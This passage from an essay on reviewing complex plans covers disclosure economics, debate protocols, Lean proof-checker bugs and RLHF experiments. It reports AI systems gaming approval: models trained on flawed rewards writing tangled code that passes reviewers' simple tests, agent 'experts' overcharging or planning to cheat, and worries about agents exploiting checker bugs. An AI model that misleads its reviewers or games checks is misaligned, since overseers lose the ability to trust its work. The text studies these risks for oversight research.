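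The evidence for these predictions is indirect. Asriyan and colleagues cite Gratton and colleagues (2021), who found that Italian politicians proposed worse and more complex laws when they expected short legislative sessions and the bureaucracy was less effective. That fits the result about bad alternatives, although Gratton and colleagues explain it differently. Nobody had tested whether rules that align financial advisers with their clients also make products more complex.

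All these results depend on the reviewer never being able to learn a plan's quality for certain. If simplifying a plan revealed its quality, planners would offer only good plans and write them simply. The results also assume that a planner can't be sure what impression its plan will make, which might not be true of an AI planner. If it had access to a copy of an AI reviewer, it could try hundreds of drafts until one reliably made a good impression. It would then no longer need complexity to protect a good plan from being misread, or have to rely on luck for a bad plan to be mistaken for a good one.

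An AI reviewer would have to weigh evidence rationally and know how reliable its own reading was. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models act as the court in cases taken from historical London trials, with a prosecution that revealed evidence in stages. The beliefs of large models correlated moderately with those of an ideal reasoner, and the beliefs of small models correlated less well. The order of the evidence still made some difference, which a planner could exploit. Small models trained against several kinds of simulated decision-maker were also 2.5 to 12 per cent better at shifting beliefs than those trained only against rational ones.

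### Silence as bad news

Planners can also leave things out, but under some conditions this gains them nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a monopolist who sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may keep quiet, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", a rational buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who may conceal data but not falsify it. The buyer adopts a policy of "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this result *unravelling*.

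Suppose a migration plan is worth 0, 4, 8 or 12 million dollars, with equal chances, depending on how well the pharmacy link works. The vendor has tested the link, knows the answer, and wants the committee's estimate to be as high as possible. If the committee inferred nothing from silence, it would value a silent vendor's plan at the average, 6 million. Vendors with plans worth 8 or 12 million would then report their results. Once the committee realises this, it infers that a silent vendor's plan is worth 0 or 4 million, and its estimate drops to 2 million. Now a vendor with a plan worth 4 million does better to report it. Only a vendor with a plan worth 0 stays silent, so the committee values a silent vendor's plan at 0.

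Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers nevertheless keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts. Unravelling stops if investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to disclose, a case that *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops further. In the hospital's terms, suppose that only half of vendors have tested the link and the committee doesn't know which. If vendors who found a value of 0 or 4 keep quiet, two-thirds of silent vendors simply haven't run the test, and their plans average 6. The other third are hiding plans that average 2. The committee should therefore value a silent vendor's plan at

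2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67

A vendor gains by hiding a 4 but not by hiding an 8, so this is an equilibrium. If keeping the old system is worth 3, the committee approves silent vendors' plans, even though in one case out of six the vendor knows its plan is worth nothing.

The rational committee isn't wrong on average about silent vendors, though it can't tell the ignorant from the secretive. A naive committee that always values silence at 6 does worse:

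| Vendors that have tested the link | Rational committee's estimate of a silent vendor's plan | Naive committee's overestimate of such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.67 | 1.33 |
| 90% | 1.85 | 3.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 4.00 |

The naive committee's estimate of 6 would be correct if every vendor reported what it knew, so the overestimate comes entirely from planners who write to win. The overestimate grows as vendors become better informed, while the rational committee learns more of the truth. Novelty can therefore help a planner who writes to win. A committee may safely assume that a vendor on its twentieth migration has tested the pharmacy link, but it can't be sure what any competent vendor would know about a new technique.

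The committee must also know which question the plan leaves unanswered. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect withholding, and Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017) lists this among the key assumptions behind unravelling. A committee that has never heard of the pharmacy link can't be suspicious of a plan that omits it. It can't treat every missing fact as bad news either, because any plan leaves out almost everything. NIH's advice not to expect detailed plans for every obstacle also gives applicants an innocent reason for silence. Asking the vendor directly whether it has tested the link removes that excuse, provided the vendor can't safely lie.

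Grossman also considers quality that a seller can't easily describe. A doctor could hardly explain an original contribution to ulcer research to a patient without years of medical training. The seller can instead guarantee against some failure that everyone can observe, and buyers will distrust anyone who offers less than a full guarantee. This works if the seller's quality alone determines the chance of failure. But the success of a records migration depends partly on the hospital's own staff, so a vendor with a good plan may reasonably refuse to offer a full guarantee.

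Adding planners doesn't necessarily lead to more disclosure. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, each informed party may reveal less because others might reveal something, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with more informed parties. Designers of debates between AI systems would need to consider this if finding and presenting evidence took the debaters real effort.

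Unravelling assumes that the planner would have mentioned good news. An AI planner may omit facts for no strategic reason, and then its silence is weaker evidence of a problem. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that models were poor at strategic silence. It tested them in a game where all players but one know a secret word and must expose the outsider without giving the word away. In all but one pairing of models, the players who knew the word won less than 6 per cent of games, largely because their clues revealed too much. Training for approval could still teach a model to leave out awkward facts, as in the earlier example of the twenty drafts, whether or not it is good at such games. An AI planner may also have less to lose by lying than a company that customers can sue. But a complete log of the files it opened and the tests it ran would show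 the reviewer what it knew, which would remove the uncertainty in Dye's model.

### Checking one claim out of several

A reviewer can often verify some of a planner's claims but not all of them. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) model a planner who can lie without penalty, and look for the rule that leads to the fewest mistakes. In one of their examples, a consultant who wants a project to go ahead regardless of the facts advises a client who can check only a few of them.

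Suppose a plan has two parts. The quality of each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the plan deserves approval if the two add up to at least 1. The reviewer has time to check only one part. If the reviewer always checks part one and approves when it reaches ½, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If the reviewer instead lets the planner choose which part to show and requires that part to reach ⅔, the decision is wrong only one time in six. Letting the planner choose would not help if the bar stayed at ½, because the planner would always show the better part and the reviewer would again be wrong a quarter of the time.

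In other cases the reviewer should choose what to check at random. Suppose a plan has three safeguards, each equally likely to work or not, and deserves approval if at least two work. The best fixed rule is wrong in a quarter of cases. If the planner must instead name two working safeguards and the reviewer tosses a coin to decide which one to test, the reviewer is wrong in only three cases in sixteen. A plan with only one working safeguard gets through half the time, whereas it would always get through if the planner picked the test.

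No rule can eliminate all mistakes. If two bad plans each differ from a good plan in a different part, both bad planners can make the same claims as the good one, and a single check can expose at most one of them. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the reviewer's chances of error on these three plans add up to at least 1. When plans have two parts, however, a reviewer using the best rule makes a mistake at most one time in three overall, because the reviewer can reject everything when good plans are rare and check a part at random when they are common.

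In plan review, the value of checkable steps therefore depends on who picks the steps to check. The model also assumes that the reviewer knows what the parts are, but a real reviewer may not if the planner decided how to divide the plan. With an AI reviewer, the assumption most likely to fail is probably that the planner can't predict which step will be checked. If the reviewer tends to test the opening steps, or steps with numbers in them, a planner trained on the reviewer's past decisions can put its effort there and neglect the rest. Developers can avoid this by having ordinary software pick the step at random. An AI reviewer may also have time to check everything that can be checked, leaving only the claims that nobody can verify in advance.

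### Quality that stays hidden afterwards

For some services, reviewers can't judge a plan even from its results. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term *credence good* for something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast such goods with clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge once they drink it. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new shoes work the same whether or not the old ones were faulty, so the driver never finds out.

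Reviewers often can't judge consequences outside their field, even after the plan has been carried out. If the vendor charges for twelve weeks of billing tests when six would have been enough, the bills come out right and the computing staff have no reason to complain. If the bills come out wrong, the vendor can blame the insurers. The committee may therefore approve many such plans without getting better at judging them, and a vendor's reputation with the committee is weak protection. A finance director could judge the work, so whether a plan is a credence good depends partly on who reviews it.

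*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) surveys the conditions under which experts have an incentive to cheat. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a standard version of this problem with specific numbers. A customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it is worth 10. Major work costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while minor work costs 2 and solves only the small one. A customer who stays away gets 1.6. If customers can't tell which work the expert did, the expert does the minor work and charges the major price. Rational customers expect this, so they pay no more than 3, and big problems go unsolved.

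The two standard remedies are liability, which requires the expert to solve the problem, and verifiability, which lets customers see which work the expert did. Under verifiability, the expert must charge the price that matches the work, so customers can judge the expert's honesty from the profit margins. With prices of 3 and 7, the expert earns 1 on either job and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. In theory, either remedy doubles the market's total gains, from 12 to 24 for four experts and four customers.

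Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, play both roles, and the customers it played did not reason this way. Under verifiability, experts with no stated objective set average prices of 4 for minor work and 7 for major work. Their profit was 2 on minor work and only 1 on major work, so a customer should have expected minor work every time and a payoff of 1, less than the payoff from staying away. Every customer bought. Experts told to maximise their own payoff set prices of 5 and 9, which gave them equal profit on both, and no customer bought. Not buying may have been lucky for those customers, because these experts also planned to cheat, although cheating would have earned them nothing extra. The theory assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest, so both the experts and the customers violated its assumptions.

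Repeated interaction brought customers into the market but did not make self-interested experts honest. Over 16 rounds in which customers could recognise individual experts but had neither remedy, customers of the self-interested experts earned 55 in total, although they would have earned 102 by staying out of the market. They kept buying once prices were low enough. Liability prevented unsolved problems, but experts still overcharged. Instructing experts to care about fairness or the total payoff nearly eliminated undertreatment, though those who cared about fairness still did a lot of unnecessary major work. These results come from one model in a stylised game, and newer models may reason better about margins.

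*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment in which customers trusted AI experts less than human ones when they couldn't see the AI's objective. Human experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish rivals by delegating to an AI whose objective customers could read. An AI planner trained on approval gives reviewers no such objective to read and no profit margin to inspect. The nearest equivalent to a profit margin is how much more approval the planner gets for one recommendation than for another. If reviewers consistently score ambitious plans above modest ones, they reward the planner for reporting big problems, and in a field they don't know, they may never learn that the problems were small.

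## The theory of checking a plan step by step

The hospital's committee can judge whether two days is long enough to test the link to the pharmacy, even though it has no good way to judge whether the whole migration will succeed. Checking a plan step by step therefore seems like a natural protection against a persuasive vendor. How well it works depends on how many of the steps the committee can check, and on whether anyone who wants to expose a flaw knows where it is.

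### How small risks add up

Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the committee doesn't notice, the flaws occur independently, and one flaw is enough to ruin the plan. The chance that a plan with n steps contains at least one such flaw is

1 − 0.99^n

If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that a plan contains at least one flaw is 4.9 per cent for 5 steps and 39.5 per cent for 50. For the fifty-step plan to be as safe as the five-step one, the chance of a flaw in each step would have to be about ten times lower.

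The calculation compares a short plan with a long one. Dividing the same plan into smaller steps doesn't add flaws. If the vendor divides each of five steps into ten, the overall chance of a flaw is still 4.9 per cent, but the committee has fifty small steps to judge instead of five large ones. That helps if the committee judges small steps better and has time to look at them.

The committee often won't have time to check every step. Suppose it checks 10 of the 50 steps at random and recognises 80 per cent of the flaws in the steps it checks. If the plan contains a single flaw, the committee catches it with probability 10/50 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. If the vendor can predict which ten steps the committee will check, that probability falls to zero, because the vendor will put the flaw in one of the other forty. A clean result is also weak evidence that the plan has no flaws. If every step had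 a 1 per cent chance of a flaw before the review, a plan that passes ten random checks still has a 34 per cent chance of containing one.

Checking a small random sample of steps is useful if the plan fails only when many steps go wrong, but not if a single flaw can ruin it. With 5 flaws among the 50 steps, the same ten checks find at least one of them 59 per cent of the time, and with 10 flaws they do so 85 per cent of the time.

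For some mathematical problems, the PCP theorem shows that a planner can rewrite a solution so that a checker who reads only three randomly chosen bits has a useful chance of detecting an error. This works because the rewriting spreads any error through the whole text. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains why the method doesn't carry over to plans. The theorem needs tasks with precise mathematical definitions, and it is false when some steps depend on a judgement that the checker can ask for but not calculate, such as a person's view of whether a contract clause is fair. In such cases, competition between two parties can still reduce the checking needed to a small amount.

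### Letting an opponent choose the step

An opponent who knows where the flaw is can save the committee most of the work of checking the plan. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who declares one of them the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

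"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a statement that the judge can assess, without listing every reason for either place. If both argue as well as possible, the result is evidence about all the lines they didn't follow.

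Debaters can also narrow a dispute over a long sequence of steps to a single step. Suppose the vendor claims that its fifty steps will replace the old records system with a working new one. It must say what state the hospital will be in after step 25, and a rival consultant says whether the error comes before or after that point. The vendor then describes the midpoint of the disputed half, and they repeat this until, after six rounds, they disagree about one step, which the committee judges. A plan with a million steps would need twenty rounds. Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting the prime numbers below a very large limit, where the debaters keep halving the disputed range until the judge has to test only one number.

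If the debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can in theory settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in games of limited length. With only one debater and no opponent, the same judge could settle only problems whose solutions it can verify directly.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent if the liar could change its answer. A written plan commits the planner in a similar way, as long as the steps are specific enough for someone to contradict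 them.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate works this well only if the opponent can find the flaw. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called this an *obfuscated argument*.

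Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but finding them is impractically hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the subclaims that no factors lie below some value X and that none lie above it. At least one subclaim must be false, but if an opponent could reliably tell which one, they could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because the argument looks so unlike an honest one.

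The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones, and Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct them. The debater starts with the answer to defend and looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then asserts that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of those assertions is false, but the opponent has little idea which. After six rounds, the error could be in any of 64 places. An opponent who knows where it is will reach it in six rounds, but one who guesses at every split will reach it one time in 64.

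A plan can have the same structure. Suppose the vendor and the rival consultant both know that no hospital of this size has ever migrated in two weeks. The vendor's schedule lists fifty tasks with plausible durations that fit into two weeks. The consultant is sure that something on the list will take far longer than planned, but can't say which task when the committee asks, so the vendor appears to have won.

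The committee can't simply side with the doubter, because a sound plan may also have fifty steps that all have to work, and a dishonest rival can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere among them. Whether the plan is sound or flawed, nearly every step that the committee checks turns out to be fine. Barnes and Christiano concluded that reviewers can trust an argument only if random checks would be enough to show when it is wrong, either because it is short or because it would take many errors to overturn it.

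The problem can arise without unusual cunning. Experts often know an answer from experience but then have to build a much longer argument that a layperson can follow, and their experience may not help them find an error in it. The evidence from the physics debates is limited because the group of debaters was small and nobody systematically tested whether other experts could have found the errors.

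### Writing the whole argument out

One remedy is to make the planner write out the entire case for the plan in steps that a person could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest opponent can then find a faulty step with little more computation than it takes to carry out the reasoning, and the judge has to examine only that step. One of their examples is a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. If the planner excludes a study as badly flawed, it must state how likely a person is to agree, say 75 per cent. If the opponent disputes this figure, several people look at the study, and the planner loses if the share who agree is too far from 75 per cent.

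Errors too small to notice can add up. If a planner biases the probabilities in each of a thousand steps by a thousandth, the outcome may change completely. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on how strongly errors in the individual judgements can affect the result. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published procedure requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though its constants were chosen to make the proof work and are a poor guide to how many would be enough in practice.

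*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out a more basic difficulty. The whole argument, written so that a person could check it, can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. This is why researchers originally wanted to explore the argument by splitting it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. A *prover* defends an answer, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

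1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the migration will finish in two weeks. The estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The prover receives an opening reward, which is larger on average the more closely the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
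3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains the difference if it named the right direction and loses it if it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate goes back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim. The prover gains or loses the difference between this verdict and the estimator's probability, again depending on the direction it named.

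Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses, and the stakes rise with each round.

In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to pursue, and lost if it couldn't find the false one. Here the prover chooses, and must find a subclaim on which the estimator is wrong. Suppose the vendor, as prover, says that four tasks will all finish on time, and both sides know that exactly one of them won't, but not which. The estimator gives each task a 75 per cent chance. The vendor picks a task and says that 75 per cent is too low. It gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average it gains nothing from a flaw that it can't locate itself.

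A vendor who did know which task would fail could pick one of the other three and gain 0.25 every time. In the theory, the estimator avoids this by drawing on the prover's own abilities: it can query the prover's strategy, much as developers can query a copy of an AI model. The theory assumes both sides have the same information about the question, so it doesn't cover a human vendor who has secretly tested the pharmacy link. To learn what that vendor knows, the committee would still need the vendor's test records.

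#### What the guarantees promise

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, *completeness* and *soundness*. Both depend on ρ (rho), a limit on how sensitive a claim may be to errors in its subclaims, and on d, the number of rounds of splitting.

Completeness protects an honest prover by guaranteeing it an expected score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), no matter how powerful or dishonest the estimator is, if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and splits the claim in a sufficiently stable way. Soundness protects the judge because, for any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few subclaims. Unlike completeness, soundness doesn't require the prover's splits to be stable.

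With ρ = 2 and three rounds, an honest prover who meets the conditions scores at least 0.0625. A prover who gets a fifth of its answers wrong has an expected score of at most 0.05 plus the margin, so training for a high score favours correct answers. This guarantee covers only averages, so a particular bad plan could still get through. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. Constructing it by the proof's method requires already having the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

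#### What stability demands

A split is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the subclaims' errors are correlated.

If all 50 steps of a plan have to work, ρ is 50. With a 1 per cent chance of an error in each step, the plan fails 39.5 per cent of the time if errors are independent and 50 per cent of the time if they never occur together. The condition has to cover the second case, which is the worst. If the plan instead works as long as at least 40 of the 50 steps do, 11 steps must fail together to ruin it, so ρ falls to 50/11, or about 4.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. For the question of whether most studies favour the drug, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable results would have to be wrong to change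 the answer.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability by conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others, and this made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's own probability instead. The fifty-step plan shows why the change matters. Suppose an estimator claims that exactly one step will fail and that each step is equally likely to be the one. This gives each step a 98 per cent chance of success, which looks close to the truth if all the steps are sound. But the claim also implies that if forty-nine steps succeed, the last one must fail, which is a very large error in a conditional probability. A definition that covered only small errors in conditional probabilities would therefore miss this tactic.

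The same tactic explains why honest planners can lose with delicate plans. Suppose that all fifty steps will work, and that the debate has one round of splitting with ρ set to 4. If the estimator is honest, the vendor scores 1/16, or 0.0625. If the estimator instead says that the plan is certain to fail, the vendor loses its opening reward. The estimator then claims that exactly one step will fail, which lets it give each step a 98 per cent chance of working without contradicting its opening claim. The vendor picks a step and the judge confirms that it will work, but the vendor gains only 0.02, so the estimator has benefited from denying the truth. With four steps instead of fifty, the estimator would have had to give each step a 75 per cent chance, and the vendor would have gained 0.25.

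A dishonest vendor whose plan has one hidden flaw would produce the same debate as the honest vendor forty-nine times out of fifty. The judge can't tell the two apart in those debates, so a protocol that rewarded the honest vendor would reward the dishonest one nearly as much. Setting ρ to 50 would restore the honest vendor's guarantee, but the guaranteed score would shrink to 1/2,500. Training would then need far more debates, because the number required grows roughly as ρ^d.

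This protection burdens honest planners. A planner with a cheap plan that has no slack may have to add backup staff or run two systems side by side, even if the original plan would have worked. In software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the prover to supply enough tests that no single one is decisive. However, the planner needs only one stable argument, which needn't follow the plan's steps. If thirty similar hospitals have completed the same fifty steps and nearly all succeeded, that record is a stable argument for a delicate plan. A plan that nobody has tried has no such record, so its planner may have to argue step by step. Requiring stability could therefore put new plans at a disadvantage even when they are good.

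### A proof with 17 million lines

Mathematical proofs are among the most fragile arguments, since one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical subclaims and debate for vaguer ones. Such software can check very long proofs. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an old conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

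A Lean proof is a *formal proof*. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) uses this term for a proof that someone has checked exhaustively, in practice with a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could not have checked the proof this thoroughly by reading it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program accepted all 1,468,418 of the proof's declarations, which are its definitions and proved statements, in a little over three minutes. If each declaration had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed flaw, the proof would have a 77 per cent chance of containing at least one.

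A program that applies the rules correctly is as reliable on the millionth step as on the first, so the length of the proof hardly matters. The danger is a fault in the program itself. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a bug in the *kernel*, the part of Lean that checks proofs. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated bug there. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Reviewers, whether people or programs, add little protection when they share the same errors.

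Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people had begun to worry that AI agents might exploit bugs in proof checkers instead of writing the proofs they were asked for, though he had not seen an agent do so without instructions. The remedy was to prove things about the checkers. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. He also describes con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, which guards against faults in Lean's compiler. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran both, along with several other checkers, on an exported copy of the Riemann proof that contained no executable code, in case the original was malicious.

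After the steps were checked, people still had to make sure that the proof was of the right statement. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement fits on one line and experts had already examined it carefully as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

Other statements are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand the formal statement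 of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The written explanation can also differ from the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof of an OpenAI result about fluid flow didn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper. Checking the proof in Lean therefore doesn't verify the paper's argument. A committee would face the same problem if a vendor used software to check a formal model of its plan and then asked the committee to approve the prose version.

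### What a real plan lacks

Few steps in a plan are as exact as a step in a Lean proof. "Test the interfaces" could mean an afternoon's work or a month's, and competent reviewers could disagree about whether it is enough. A more precise step, such as "convert 400,000 records with fewer than ten errors", is still a prediction. Software can check some parts exactly, such as whether the costs add up or whether any task starts before one it depends on. The remaining steps each keep some chance of failure, and over fifty steps those chances accumulate as before.

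Plans also lack a complete specification. Nobody can define a successful migration in one line and have experts confirm that nothing is missing. A specification for one hospital might cover patient safety, billing and staff workload but omit the medication data it sends to other hospitals, which is where the VA's coding error did harm. If the committee approved any plan that provably met the specification, vendors would have a reason to save money on whatever it left out, and a plan with a sound proof could still be bad.

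The last difference is that the steps of a plan affect one another. Once someone has proved a lemma, nothing later in the proof can make it false. But a successful test of the pharmacy link in March is weak evidence that the link will work in April if the hospital replaces its network in between. Five steps form 10 pairs, and fifty steps form 1,225. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of interfering badly, the chance of at least one bad interaction would be about 1 per cent for the five-step plan and 71 per cent for the fifty-step plan, even if every step were sound on its own. Dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't create such problems, but it can spread a problem that one reviewer might have noticed across two steps that different reviewers approve. Trained AI agents can also arrive at strategies whose steps do harm only in combination.

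Planners can reduce interactions by keeping steps apart. If the hospital converts and tests its laboratory records before it changes anything in the pharmacy, it has fewer combinations to check and will know where to look when something breaks. But the migration takes longer, and in the meantime the nurses have to work with two systems at once. The committee should check that interaction too.

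## Experiments that train AI systems to win approval

Training on approval may teach an AI planner to mislead reviewers without anyone intending it. Researchers have tested this by training language models against a reviewer and measuring whether the reviewer's verdicts get worse. They have mostly used tasks with known answers, such as reading questions, programs and mathematics problems, because real plans take too long to score. They varied the training, but no study randomly assigned length, novelty or any of the other properties to the output. The experiments can therefore show that training changes how easy a text is to check, but they can't separate the effects of the six properties.

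### Programs that reviewers could no longer follow

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a stand-in for human judgement supplies the reward. One model, built on Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other, built on Deepseek-Coder-7B, wrote Python programs to solve assigned problems. Both models are small by current standards.

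For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two AI responses. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they observed reviewers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated better with the reviewers' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

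Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
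| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the extra approval was overestimate. If the models were writing to inform before this training, exploitability was roughly 6 to 14 percentage points of approval. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so its results are not explained by the trained models failing on harder problems. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the results either.

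After training, the model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job and that a reader can check separately. They also had more complex control flow, with more loops and conditions to keep track of. In one case, the original model's program was wrong but clearly laid out, and the reviewers saw without running any tests that it didn't handle one condition. They couldn't follow the trained model's program for the same problem, so they wrote three tests and approved it when it passed them. It passed only 32.6 per cent of the full set of tests, while the program they had rejected passed 58.1 per cent.

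If the reviewers had picked three tests at random from the full set, the worse program would have passed all three only about 3 per cent of the time. But people write simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing them. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A hospital committee that can't follow a tangled schedule may likewise fall back on a few predictable questions. However, the model's programs changed in several ways at once, so the study can't show how many of the false positives came from the programs' structure.

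Wen and colleagues also trained comparison models on true correctness, rewarding programs only if they passed every test. These models improved at the tasks, and reviewers' false positives rose much less. Reviewers of the programs became more confident and better calibrated, but reviewers of the answers often said they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded good explanations. The flawed reward therefore seems to be the main cause of the misleading output, since reinforcement learning with an accurate reward had much milder effects.

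The problem may be difficult to detect from a model's internal activity. A probe of that activity had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, but a similar probe did little better than chance on the model that had only learned from a flawed reward.

### Missing passages and a limit on program length

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a passage without receiving the passage, so they could not determine whether an answer was correct. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases was not enough to determine the answer, so it had little chance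 of learning to answer correctly.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore probably not the only cause of the original pattern. They did not repeat the human reviews. They accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but think the original study probably overstated the effect considerably.

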